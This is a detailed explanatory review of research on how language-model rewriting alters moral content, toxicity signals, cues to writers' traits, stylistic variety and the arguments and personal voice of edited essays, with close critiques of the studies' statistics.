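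The team also asked models to make one named foundation more or less prominent. The models were better at emphasizing a foundation than de-emphasizing it. When revising, all twelve raised the moral scores on request, but the reductions were smaller, and two (EuroLLM and Aya) raised the scores when asked to lower them. When continuing a text, ten of the twelve produced higher scores even when asked to make the foundation less prominent.

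Drawing a model's attention to morality when it summarises news also seems to make it add moral framing, even when the aim is only to preserve what is there. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) had Llama 3 70B summarise articles from one of the news collections that Greco and colleagues used. Eight media experts compared the summaries and explained their ratings in comments. With a plain request, 3% of the comments were about moral framing that the model had added to neutral passages. This rose to 14% when the prompt asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing, and to 23% when the model first had to list the article's moral words.

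Greco and colleagues tested GPT-4o only on the rewriting task, using one news collection and the Reddit posts. When asked for a plain rewrite, it preserved the average moral scores. When asked to emphasise morality, it raised them slightly for news and barely at all for Reddit, and it added no moral content to neutral texts. The paper's main text describes these results as closely in line with those of the smaller models. That is fair for plain rewriting, but according to the appendix, GPT-4o, unlike the smaller models, did not amplify moral content much when asked to.

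This check is also less informative about reordering than about amounts because it averages scores over whole groups of texts. If as many texts moved from care to fairness as from fairness to care, the averages would stay the same.

### What human editors and readers would add

Greco and colleagues did not compare the AI revisions with human revisions of the same texts, and that comparison can matter a lot. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that human revisions of essays usually changed each category of emotional vocabulary by less than 5%, far less than model edits did. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for moral foundations.

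Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four models polish online messages. As a partial substitute for a human baseline, they also translated each message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it. They then measured how well a classifier's toxicity rankings of the reworded messages matched human annotators' scores for the originals. Back-translation changed 21% of the words and kept 92% of the classifier's correlation with the annotators' scores. Llama 3.1 8B changed 36% of the words and kept only 42% of the correlation.

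The different amounts of rewording explain only part of this gap. Across all of Chen and Chen's conditions, accuracy on toxicity fell by about 10 percentage points for each 10% of words changed. At that rate, back-translation should have lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but it lowered it by 8. So polishing seems to remove more hostility than rewording alone would. A human copyeditor would probably cut many of the same insults, but the comparison with back-translation can't test that.

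Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the twelve models in the moral foundations study, where its vertical shifts were tiny (0.018 for revising and 0.015 for rewriting). One likely reason the same model barely changed moral content but removed most signs of hostility is that the texts differed. News makes up most of the moral texts in Greco and colleagues' sample, and it contains fewer insults to remove than online comments do. The requests also differed, since "Please polish this message before I send it" encourages a model to make the text more courteous.

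The measures differ too. Chen and Chen tested whether the most hostile messages still stood out from the rest, which cannot be determined from an average change. Moral content is also distinct from hostility, since a post that calls a policy cruel can lose its swearing and still be about cruelty.

The two overlap, however. In one of Chen and Chen's examples, a writer predicts that "some drunk moron will start another one soon". Llama changes this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the prediction but removes the person to blame. This is a moral change in the ordinary sense, though a classifier looking for five moral foundations might not detect it.

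Unfamiliar style explains only part of Chen and Chen's result. When they retrained their classifier on polished messages, it recovered 39% of the accuracy it had lost on toxicity. Greco and colleagues did not run a similar check with ME2-BERT.

The moral foundations study also had no human readers judge the moral content of the edited texts. The news summaries suggest that this could matter. The media experts rated how well each summary kept the moral framing of its article. Plain summaries averaged 2.83 out of 5, and those written with a request to preserve the framing averaged 3.46. When the experts explained why they had rated two summaries differently, 58% of their comments on the plain summaries were about lost moral framing.

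Summaries have to leave things out, so they will lose more than revisions that keep the original length. Some of the moral language they lose is in quotations, which made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the moral words. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations each, and the plain summaries averaged 1.2. A revision could easily lose moral language the same way, by turning a campaigner's angry quotation into a neutral report of "criticism" that leaves out the condemnation.

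Liscio and colleagues also had crowd workers highlight the morally framed passages in each article and rate how well each summary preserved them. These ratings did not correlate significantly with any of the automatic scores, including a count of the moral words that remained in the summary. Only two workers rated each article, and the average ratings for the different prompts fell in a narrow range (3.15 to 3.40), so a weak correlation is not surprising. The result is still a reason to be careful with conclusions about moral framing that rest only on automatic scores, including the reassuring one about vertical shifts.

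### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the moral foundations test on models from 2026. The closest recent work, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), examined the internal activity of 14 models instead of their edits, including versions of three models that Greco and colleagues had tested. It found that the models represent the five foundations as distinct directions, in a way that matches human judgments. Pushing the activity along one of these directions changed the models' moral outputs predictably. So if a model does replace an appeal to care with an appeal to fairness, it can probably distinguish the two, and may simply favor a phrasing that happens to express a different concern.

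Newer models could be better or worse than the twelve in the study. Given the same request to polish a message, Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the words and kept 94% of the accuracy on toxicity, while Llama 3.1 8B changed 36% and kept 42%. Because models differ this much, the 2024 results are a poor guide to any particular writing assistant in use now. A repeat of the study should report how many words each model changed as well as the moral scores, because a model can preserve moral content by rewording carefully or by hardly editing at all.

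## Social references and the writer's values after rewriting

Researchers score the moral content of texts, but they also use texts to estimate the writers' values. For example, a classifier can predict from someone's Facebook posts, somewhat better than chance, whether that person cares a lot about loyalty. It can use anything in the writing that correlates with the value, such as how often the person mentions family. Rewriting could therefore make the predictions less accurate even if the moral content of each post stayed the same.

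Most of the evidence on this comes from Sourati and colleagues. Their 2024 preprint, *Secret Keepers*, describes the effect of rewriting on these predictions as slight. Their longer paper, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, reports nearly the same numbers but presents the effect as a threat to psychology and other fields that study people through their language.

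### Texts by people with known traits

The team used four collections in which researchers had recorded something about the writers separately from the texts.

| Texts | Writers | Recorded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 2,691 users | Moral values (a questionnaire on the five foundations) |
| Essays written as a stream of consciousness | 2,348 psychology students | Personality |
| Short essays reacting to news articles | 57 crowd workers | Empathy |
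| Speeches in the US Congress | 710 members | Party, gender and age |

The data on these traits came from outside the writing, so the team could check a classifier against something other than a reader's impression. The empathy results need the most caution because they come from 57 people who wrote between 1 and 72 essays each.

The two main prompts were "Rephrase the following text" and the grammar prompt, which also allowed any "other revisions that are necessary". In the preprint, the grammar prompt preserved the signs of writers' traits somewhat better, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The 2026 paper adds ten more prompts, including requests to polish, shorten or formalise the text, and reports similar trends for all of them.

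The models were GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, all old by August 2026. The third model is listed as Llama 2 in the preprint and Llama 3 in the journal paper. Most of the figures for the two are identical, so they probably come from the same rewrites under different labels.

### How much of the signal survives

The team split the writers into high and low scorers on each questionnaire and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from their original texts. They then applied the same classifiers to the rewrites. Their measure of success was F1, which for a single label is

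F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a writer who correctly gets the label, a false alarm is one who wrongly gets it, and a miss is one who should have got it but didn't. The team averaged F1 over the labels. With two equally common labels, random guessing scores about 0.5.

For moral values, F1 fell from 0.640 on the originals to 0.578 on the rewrites. That sounds like a small loss, but guessing alone would score 0.521, so the classifiers had only 0.119 to lose:

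(0.640 − 0.578) ÷ (0.640 − 0.521) = 0.062 ÷ 0.119 ≈ 52%

About half of the above-chance signal disappeared. For party, F1 fell from 0.664 to 0.591, with a chance level of 0.490:

(0.664 − 0.591) ÷ (0.664 − 0.490) = 0.073 ÷ 0.174 ≈ 42%

The same calculation gives losses of 47% for empathy, 39% for personality and 36% for gender. The loss for age was 85%, though the classifiers were poor at sorting speakers into four age groups even before rewriting (F1 of 0.351, against 0.244 for guessing). These percentages are rough, because F1 is not a direct measure of information.

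The average for moral values combines very different results. The score for predicting how much a writer values authority fell from 0.649 to 0.548, close to the chance level of 0.534. Purity lost 70% of its above-chance signal, and loyalty lost 60%. Fairness fell from 0.635 to 0.521, slightly below chance, but care rose from 0.619 to 0.648.

The result for fairness probably overstates the loss. The team kept only the classifier runs that beat chance on the original posts, which left 134 runs for fairness and more than 1,200 for each of the other four values. Apparently, most runs could not predict fairness even from unedited posts. With so few runs left, those that beat chance by luck could account for much of the apparent loss.

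Sourati and colleagues suggest that predictions of care improved because developers train models to be helpful and avoid harm, which encourages caring language. But adding the same amount of caring language to everyone's posts would not help a classifier tell people apart. The models would have to add more of it for people who care more, or remove words that had been misleading the classifier. The preprint contains slight evidence of this. The correlation between a writer's care score and their use of social words rose from 0.05 in the original posts to between 0.07 and 0.10 in the rewrites.

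### Why the two papers describe the same loss differently

In 2024 the team relied mainly on a count of how many classifiers got significantly worse. They tested each combination of classifier, model and prompt separately, using a strict significance threshold because there were so many tests. By this count, 31% of the classifiers for gender and 25% of those for empathy got worse, with lower shares for the other traits. The team therefore described significant declines as "infrequent" in the preprint.

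A count like this can miss real losses. The average drop for moral values was about 0.355 standard deviations of the run-to-run differences. A test on 40 runs, the number of random seeds the team used, would turn that into a t statistic of

0.355 × √40 ≈ 2.2

which passes the usual threshold for a single test but not a strict threshold for many. The 2026 paper relies instead on a test that pools all 5,196 runs for moral values:

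0.355 × √5,196 ≈ 25.6

Pooling the runs leaves the effect the same size but makes the evidence for it look overwhelming. The pooled test exaggerates the certainty, because the runs reuse the same few thousand texts with different random seeds. The test also appears in the preprint, with less emphasis.

So the disagreement is about presentation. "Slight" fairly describes a six-point drop in F1, and the stronger wording from 2026 is fair if the drop is compared with how far above guessing the classifiers originally scored. The second comparison seems more useful, since an analyst gains nothing from the part of the score that guessing would earn.

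The amount of text per writer may matter too. In the preprint, fewer classifiers got worse when given all of a person's essays together than when given single essays. This suggests that people who judge writers by individual edited posts would lose more accuracy. However, combining the essays left only 57 cases, which also makes a real drop harder to detect.

### The direction of the errors

If rewriting only blurred the signs of a writer's traits, a classifier's extra errors would go in both directions. To test this, the team took the texts the classifier had labelled correctly before rewriting and counted how many switched to each wrong label afterwards.

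Classifiers made their most one-sided errors on party, mistaking Republicans for Democrats far more often than the reverse (d = 1.35). They also tended to misclassify speakers as older (1.09) and male (0.37), although in the preprint Llama's gender errors were about equally common in both directions. Rewriting made the writers of Facebook posts appear to have stronger moral concerns (0.61), especially about care (1.54). It made the writers of news essays appear less empathetic (0.35) and the writers of student essays less extraverted (0.52).

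Here d is the average gap between the two kinds of switch, divided by how much that gap varied between classifier runs. A large d means the gap consistently went the same way across runs. It doesn't mean that individual texts changed much, or that a human reader would notice, since only classifiers made the guesses.

Sourati and colleagues combine these results into one profile, in which rewritten texts seem to come from an older, liberal man with stronger moral concerns and less empathy. No single text contributed to every part of this profile. The evidence on party, age and gender comes from a collection of congressional speeches going back to the 1870s, the evidence on morality from Facebook posts, and the evidence on empathy from 57 crowd workers. No one has tested whether polishing a Facebook post makes its writer look more like a Democrat.

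The shift toward stronger moral concern need not conflict with Greco and colleagues' finding that plain revision hardly changes the average amount of moral expression, because a classifier's predictions of a person's values can depend on words with no moral content. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the Facebook posts, it removed most of the swearing, cut angry words and added positive ones, and any of these changes could make a writer look more caring.

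A lean in one direction can also lower F1 without destroying any information. Imagine 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and a classifier that labels 33 of each correctly, for an F1 of 0.66. Rewriting then moves every speech the same distance toward the Democratic side of the scale. The classifier now labels 44 Democrats correctly but only 18 Republicans:

Democratic label: 88 ÷ (88 + 32 + 6) ≈ 0.70

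Republican label: 36 ÷ (36 + 6 + 32) ≈ 0.49

The average is 0.59, almost exactly the drop the team found for party. But the speeches are still in the same order from most Republican to most Democratic, and moving the classifier's cut-off would restore the original result.

This invented case doesn't prove that the real loss happened that way, but the team did find that predictions on rewritten texts were more lopsided for all six traits, most of all for party. Authority seems to need a different explanation, because it lost nearly all its signal but is not among the values for which the team reports a noticeable lean.

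### Whether social words become rarer

LIWC's "Social" category covers both social references and words for social behaviour, such as "care", "attack" and "deserve". Both papers give the category's share of all words in the congressional speeches. The table averages the figures for men and women.

| Speeches | 2026 paper | 2024 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 6.4% | 11.3% |
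| GPT-3.5, grammar | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini, rephrase | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| Gemini, grammar | 7.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama, rephrase | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| Llama, grammar | 7.8% | 11.7% |

In the 2026 figures, social words fell by about a fifth whether GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches or corrected their grammar. They fell by 16% when Gemini rephrased the speeches and by 4% when it corrected the grammar, while Llama left them almost unchanged. In the 2024 figures, social words became more common in five of the six cases, and the largest change was a 10% rise when Llama rephrased.

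The two papers give identical figures for articles such as "the", so they probably use the same speeches and rewrites but different lists of social words. Both describe merging the 2007 and 2022 versions of LIWC. Perhaps the social category came from one version in the preprint and the other in the journal paper.

Another table in the 2026 paper fits the older figures better. It covers GPT-3.5's rephrasing of all four collections, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1. The social-word score rose from 0.543 to 0.614 in the Facebook posts and from 0.452 to 0.483 in the student essays. It did not change significantly in the news essays or the speeches, although the other table shows a drop of a fifth for the speeches. Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting increases socially oriented language, which is hard to reconcile with their percentages for GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

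The kind of text probably matters as well as the list. People often leave out the subject of a sentence on Facebook, and a model that completes the sentence has to supply one. "Off to moms for the weekend" might become "We are going to my mother's house for the weekend", which adds a "we". Pronouns in general became more common in the rephrased Facebook posts but rarer in the student essays, and in the speeches their score fell from 0.521 to 0.246.

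A speech has more social references for a model to remove. Suppose a senator says, "My friends on the other side, we owe these families an answer," and a model rewrites this as "These families deserve an answer." The rewrite drops "my friends" and "we", but the share of social words may well go up, because "deserve" counts as a social word and the new sentence is very short. Counting only references to people would answer the question better than counting all social words.

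Women still used a higher proportion of social words than men in all six sets of rewrites. In the 2026 figures for the original speeches, social words made up 7.5% of men's words and 8.3% of women's. After GPT-3.5 had corrected the grammar, the shares were 6.0% and 6.6%. But if only the women had used the tool, their 6.6% would have been below the men's unedited 7.5%, and an analyst comparing the speeches would have found that men used more social words.

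Neither paper compares these changes with human edits of the same speeches.

### Whether words still go with values

The team also tested whether words that correlate with a value in the original texts still do after rewriting. The test recalculates each correlation on the rewrites, so it avoids one weakness of the classifier results, which depend on patterns learned from unedited prose. The table shows some correlations between Facebook users' moral values and the words they use, before and after an AI was asked to rephrase their texts.

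| Value and type of word | Original | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and friends | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty and family | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Authority and family | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Authority and religion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Purity and religion | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Purity and impurity | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

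All of these links are weak. Even a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's purity scores. Most of the links also barely changed after rewriting, at least with GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

Sourati and colleagues nevertheless list the link between loyalty and friend words as lost, because it was significant in the originals and not in the rewrites. Before rounding, the correlation went from 0.075 to 0.060. With 3,641 texts, the standard error of a correlation this small is about

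1 ÷ √3,641 ≈ 0.017

so 0.060 is 3.6 standard errors from zero and clearly significant. (There are more texts than Facebook users, so some people must appear more than once. Counting each of the 2,691 users once would still leave 3.1 standard errors.) The paper gives p = 0.080 with an interval from −0.005 to 0.115. It gives exactly the same p-value and interval for the link between extraversion and pronouns, so one set was probably copied from the other by mistake. Under Gemini, the link between loyalty and friend words remains significant in the paper's own supplementary table.

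Even a correct p-value of 0.080 would not show that the link had weakened. A result can cross the threshold for significance while hardly changing, so the test should be whether 0.075 and 0.060 differ from each other. For two correlations measured on the same *n* texts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(2(1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

where ρ is the correlation between the original and rewritten shares of friend words. If ρ is 0.8, which is a guess, the standard error is about 0.010 and the drop of 0.015 is only 1.4 standard errors. That could easily be chance. If ρ were 0.9 the drop would be borderline significant, but still too small to matter for most purposes.

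The problem is clearest for Llama, where the correlation was 0.07 both before and after rephrasing, yet counts as not significant afterward. The intervals for Llama's Facebook rewrites are nearly twice as wide as those for the other models, which implies that the team had little more than a quarter as many texts for Llama. Links lose significance more easily in a smaller sample, which explains part of the finding that Llama preserved the signs of moral values worst, but probably not all of it. The link between authority and religious words fell from 0.16 to 0.06 when Llama rephrased, and the link between purity and religious words fell by about half.

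In the original posts, people who score high on purity used slightly fewer words from the list for impurity, which includes "sin" and "defiled". This link fell to about zero under all three models. The loss looks real, since the change with GPT-3.5 was 0.08, more than three standard errors even on a cautious calculation. Words like "sacred" still go with valuing purity, with a correlation of 0.21 in the originals, 0.22 after GPT-3.5 rephrased the posts and 0.19 after Gemini did. The summary table in the main paper could give the opposite impression, because it marks the link between purity and "sanctity" as lost.

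Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, gives three examples of weakened links: between loyalty and friend words, between extraversion and pronouns (from 0.064 to 0.055), and between a speaker's age and words about the future (from −0.090 to −0.037). The third change is more substantial, but with 710 speakers even that change is uncertain.

After rewriting, the classifiers could hardly predict how much a person values authority. But words about family still correlated with valuing authority about as strongly as before, and so did words about religion, except in Llama's rewrites. Some of the information is evidently still in the text, and the classifiers probably failed to detect it in an unfamiliar style. Training new classifiers on rewritten posts would likely recover some of the lost performance, as it did for hostility in Chen and Chen's study.

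### Variety of style since ChatGPT

The 2026 paper also tests whether writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The team scored 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from Patch and 80,238 abstracts from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, on five measures of complexity, such as the range of vocabulary. They tracked how much the scores varied between texts each month. After ChatGPT's release, variation trended downward in all three, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike and the trend for news was barely significant (p = 0.049). On Reddit and arXiv, but not in news, the share of text that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later changes in variation. However, the Reddit test allowed for delays of up to 20 months in a series of 83 months, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. The rewriting experiment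 is firmer evidence that models can make writing more uniform. Most of the significant reductions in variation were between 21% and 50%, though Llama's grammar corrections made the abstracts slightly more varied. AI has probably made some online writing more uniform, but the monthly trends can't show by how much because there is no comparison group unaffected by ChatGPT.

### Privacy

Weaker signs of a writer's traits can also be beneficial. Employers, advertisers and governments can use the same methods to guess someone's politics or personality without asking. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that losing these cues may reduce the risk of surveillance and discrimination.

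Rewriting text with one of these models would only modestly protect a writer's privacy. On average, the classifiers still beat chance for all six traits, and anyone who retrained them on rewritten text could probably do better. Errors that lean in one direction also create another risk. If a classifier labels a Republican as a Democrat, the writer's politics stay private, but anyone who relies on the label may treat them as a Democrat.

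## Argument and personal voice in edited student essays

An essay contains a position, the reasons for it and often a personal story, so a model can change more in an essay than in a tweet. Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues studied such changes in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, released in March 2026 and revised in August. In one experiment, three models revised 86 essays about self-driving cars. In another, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some of them with a model's help. The team concludes that language models consistently alter the meaning people intend. That seems right for requests that invite rewriting, but the changes were much smaller when the researchers asked the models only to correct grammar.

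### Eighty-six essays and five requests

Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) collected the essays in *ArgRewrite V.2* from 86 people, mostly students, at two universities in Pittsburgh. Everyone read the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars, summarised both sides, and then argued for one in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. An expert sent each writer a list of the draft's strengths and weaknesses, and the writer then revised the draft.

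Abdulhai's team dates the essays to 2021, but they are probably older. Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues had presented results from the same 86 writers by May 2021, in *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing*, and one writer calls a fatal crash from March 2018 recent. Either way, the writers finished before ChatGPT existed, so their own revisions show how people edited without it.

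The team gave the first drafts to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of request.

| Name in the paper | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

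Calling these edits "minimal" is misleading. The paper describes them as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix is a request for rephrasing with a limit on length: "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

Researchers compared how often each word appeared in student essays before and after editing. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the word frequencies are identical and rises as they differ more. The writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When the prompt included expert feedback, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476 for general revisions and 0.570 for minimal ones, so it changed the vocabulary more when asked for minimal edits.

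### Fewer pronouns, more emotional words

In general revisions, the three models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. In minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31 to 56% and adjectives rose by 40 to 87%. The writers' own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%.

General revisions also increased positive words by 37 to 54% and negative words by 24 to 38%, while human revisions again usually changed them by less than 5%. These are relative increases, so a 500-word essay with 20 positive words would have 27 to 31 after a revision that kept its length. The phrase "roughly doubling" in the paper's introduction overstates both increases.

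The human writers did more than touch up their drafts. Kashefi and colleagues classified 997 of the 1,627 sentence-level changes between the first and second drafts (61%) as changes to content, including 154 to claims and 262 to reasoning. But the writers deleted only 324 of their 2,216 original sentences and modified 777, which left about half as they were. Because writers could change an argument substantially while the overall mix of words stayed almost the same, counts of pronouns and adjectives measure style much better than meaning.

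The comparison is also between a model and the author, who is free to change their mind. It does not include another person editing the same draft with the same instructions.

### Grammar edits with and without the expert's feedback

In the main analysis, the models received the expert's feedback along with the request. The team included the feedback to make the comparison with the writers fair, but it makes the grammar edits hard to interpret. One sample message criticised an essay for its unclear stance and because it did "not include a rebuttal". A model given this message and a request to fix the grammar has conflicting instructions, and adding a rebuttal may be a reasonable way to follow them.

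This seems to have happened in one of the paper's sample essays, which supports self-driving cars. In its grammar edit, gpt-5-mini added worries about hacking, legal liability and lost jobs. The writer's revision also added a passage about opponents' fears, so the same feedback probably prompted both additions.

The team also ran every request without the feedback and reported the results in the appendix. They measured how far the essays moved in a two-dimensional map of their embeddings. With one embedding model, leaving out the feedback reduced the shift that grammar edits caused by about two-thirds, from 0.042 to 0.013 for gpt-5-mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini.

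A second embedding model, MiniLM, allows a comparison between grammar edits and minimal edits, both without feedback:

| Model | Grammar | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.051 | 0.240 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.039 | 0.347 |

The grammar edits moved the essays about a fifth as far as the minimal edits did for gpt-5-mini, and about a ninth as far for Gemini. The changes in parts of speech show a similar contrast. The scale on the chart for grammar edits with feedback extends down to −40%, while the scale on the chart without feedback extends only to about −10%.

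Feedback doesn't explain the larger changes in the same way. Measured with MiniLM, removing feedback lowered the shift from minimal edits for gpt-5-mini (from 0.294 to 0.240) but raised it for Gemini (from 0.312 to 0.347). Emotional vocabulary changed more without feedback than with it. So a model prompted to rewrite an essay makes large changes even without the expert's comments, whereas most of the shift under a grammar-only prompt seems to come from those comments.

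The abstract says that the grammar edits it describes were made with expert feedback. But many readers will assume the result applies to someone who pastes in an essay and asks for a grammar check, and the appendix suggests that such an essay would change far less. None of the five prompts asked the model to keep the writer's voice or position.

### Conclusions before and after editing

The paper's clearest example of changed meaning is labeled a grammar edit. The writer had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku changed these conclusions to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

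The edit reverses the writer's reason. The original said the disadvantages of self-driving cars were greater, but the edited version implies they are not, and it turns an objection to the cars into a case for waiting for better ones. The edited sentence also makes little sense, because it gives a point in favour of the cars as the reason for not being ready. This looks more like a mistake than a deliberate attempt to moderate the argument, but it is still serious because the writer could easily miss it in a paragraph that otherwise reads smoothly.

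Abdulhai and colleagues say that the edits push essays toward supporting self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples and don't count how many of the 86 essays changed sides. The appendix shows all five of gpt-5-mini's edits for three essays, and two of those essays keep their original position in every edit. One supports the cars and the other opposes them, although the minimal edit weakens the critic's claim that they create "more danger than the convenience is worth" to the claim that convenience "may not outweigh the risks".

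The third essay is more revealing because its draft had no clear position. The writer described a car crash that injured some of a roommate's friends, discussed both sides, and ended up "wary" of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. The grammar and minimal edits kept that ending. When the writer revised the essay, they turned it into an argument against the technology and added that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". In the general revision, gpt-5-mini wrote "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". The completion and expansion were also in favour of development under regulation.

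The writer and the model both made the position clearer, but in opposite directions. An editor with only the draft could not have known which way the writer would go. A careful human editor would probably have asked the writer, whereas gpt-5-mini wrote a moderate policy position in the first person. Readers would have good reason to think the writer held that view.

### Whether the writer's "I" disappears

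The team interprets the fall in pronouns as a move away from first-person, experience-based writing. A count of all pronouns is a rough guide to this, because it includes "it", "they" and "who" as well as "I" and "we". The essay about the crash shows why the difference matters. These are counts of first-person words in each version:

| Version | I, me, my | we, us, our |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 5 | 10 |
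| Writer's own revision | 6 | 17 |
| Grammar edit | 5 | 8 |
| Minimal edit | 5 | 6 |
| General revision | 7 | 2 |

Every edit keeps "I", and the general revision uses it slightly more often, but "we" mostly disappears. The draft lists the things that distract "us" when "we" drive, which includes the writer among the people at fault. The general revision attributes the same causes of accidents to "human drivers". The writer's own revision uses "we" more often, partly to argue about what society should do.

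One essay edited by one model can't establish a pattern, and the essay in favour of self-driving cars is different. Its only "I" was in the phrase "I understand, however", which both the minimal edit and the writer's own revision removed.

Even when an edit keeps the first person, the voice may not be the writer's. In the minimal edit of the crash essay, gpt-5-mini added that the accident "has haunted me", which the writer had not said. In the general revision, it attributed the crash to road conditions, a lapse of attention and "impaired driving judgment". The draft had mentioned tiredness, distraction and alcohol only as things that affect drivers in general. The revision therefore adds a damaging claim about a real driver, and the writer may not know whether it is true. Counting pronouns would not reveal either addition, and the first might even be recorded as a gain in personal voice.

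### One hundred essays about money and happiness

For the second experiment, the team recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each person received $8 to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" The team randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked.

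The team classed 28 of the 55 people as light users, because they reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their text and the transcripts supported this. The other 27 were heavy users. Some of the light users had asked for arguments or comments on a draft, and 12 had refused to let the model generate any of the essay.

GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. At one point the paper calls this "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which sounds as though 70% of the essays changed sides. The actual difference is smaller. If the reported significance test (t = −2.439) compared the shares of neutral essays in the two groups, those shares must have been about 42% and 71%:

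0.71 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 1.69

*t* ≈ (0.71 − 0.42) ÷ 0.118 ≈ 2.5

Here 0.118 is the standard error for groups of 45 and 27 people. On this reconstruction, about 19 people in each group wrote a neutral essay, and the gap between the groups was 29 percentage points. That gap is still large, but the evidence for it is moderate. The paper gives the p-value as 0.017 in one place and as below 0.036 in another.

Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the control group found theirs. The difference in voice was very large, about 1.4 standard deviations (calculated from the reported t of 5.799), while the difference in creativity was about half a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the essay or how much they had struggled to write it, but the study had so few people that it could easily have missed a difference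 in satisfaction of less than half a standard deviation. An abstract for a related conference version, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, reports the same loss of creativity and voice among 50 users, who may be some of the same people.

The essays also differed in their arguments. People writing alone relied more on personal experience, while heavy users' essays contained more statistics and expert opinion. Part of this difference comes from the rules of the experiment, since the control group could not use the internet and had no easy way to look up a statistic. Still, two of the heavy users' sample essays cite the same 2010 study, which found that happiness stops rising at an income of around $75,000. The writers were strangers using the same model, and each might have found any of dozens of studies by searching alone.

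### Who chose to let the model write

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People who care little about the question, or want to finish quickly and collect their $8, may be more likely to let a model write the essay. They may also be more likely to have no firm opinion about money. If so, heavy users would have written more neutral essays even without AI.

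The fair test compares everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. Suppose the 28 light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, which would mean about 12 of them. Adding the 19 heavy users gives

31 ÷ 55 ≈ 56%

compared with 42% in the control group. The gap of 14 points has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. An experiment of this size is too small to show that access to a model makes essays more neutral, unless the effect is very large.

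The transcripts suggest that the neutrality came from both the users and the model. One heavy user asked for an introduction arguing a balanced position, that money is necessary up to a point but can't provide true happiness. However, the user had begun by asking the model for ideas, and its list included the suggestion that money matters less once people have met their basic needs. Another user asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, and then a passage that would do justice to both, just after GPT-4o-mini had answered the essay question by dividing it into those two perspectives.

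The team says that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions. This may be true of some, but the study didn't measure those opinions. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing habits but had no question about money. The team could easily have tested whether the model changed what people said by asking for their views first and comparing them with the essays. This would also have reduced the problem of self-selection, because each person's earlier answer would serve as a baseline.

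This objection applies less to the loss of voice. People who let a model write most of an essay have good reason to say it doesn't sound like them, whatever kind of people they are. But this also makes the finding less surprising.

Using a model as the judge makes the stance labels somewhat uncertain. One person in the control group wrote that money can lead to happiness "for some people" and explained when it does. GPT-4o could reasonably label this as a yes or as neutral. Model-written essays tend to use words such as "multifaceted" to signal balance, which might lead GPT-4o to label a borderline essay neutral even if the opinion is the same. Human readers could label all 72 essays from the two groups in about a day, and their labels would show whether this matters.

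### More emotional words and a more neutral tone

The increase in emotional words and the finding by Wang's team that rephrasing tweets moved their sentiment toward neutral can both be true. Abdulhai's team counted positive and negative words separately, whereas in a sentiment score they cancel out.

Suppose a slightly negative 500-word essay has 24 positive words and 30 negative ones. A model revises it without changing its length, increasing the positive words by 50% and the negative words by 30%, both within the ranges the team found.

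| | Positive | Negative | Total | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 30 | 54 | −6 |
| Revised | 36 | 39 | 75 | −3 |

The essay has 39% more emotional words, but its overall tone is only half as far from neutral.

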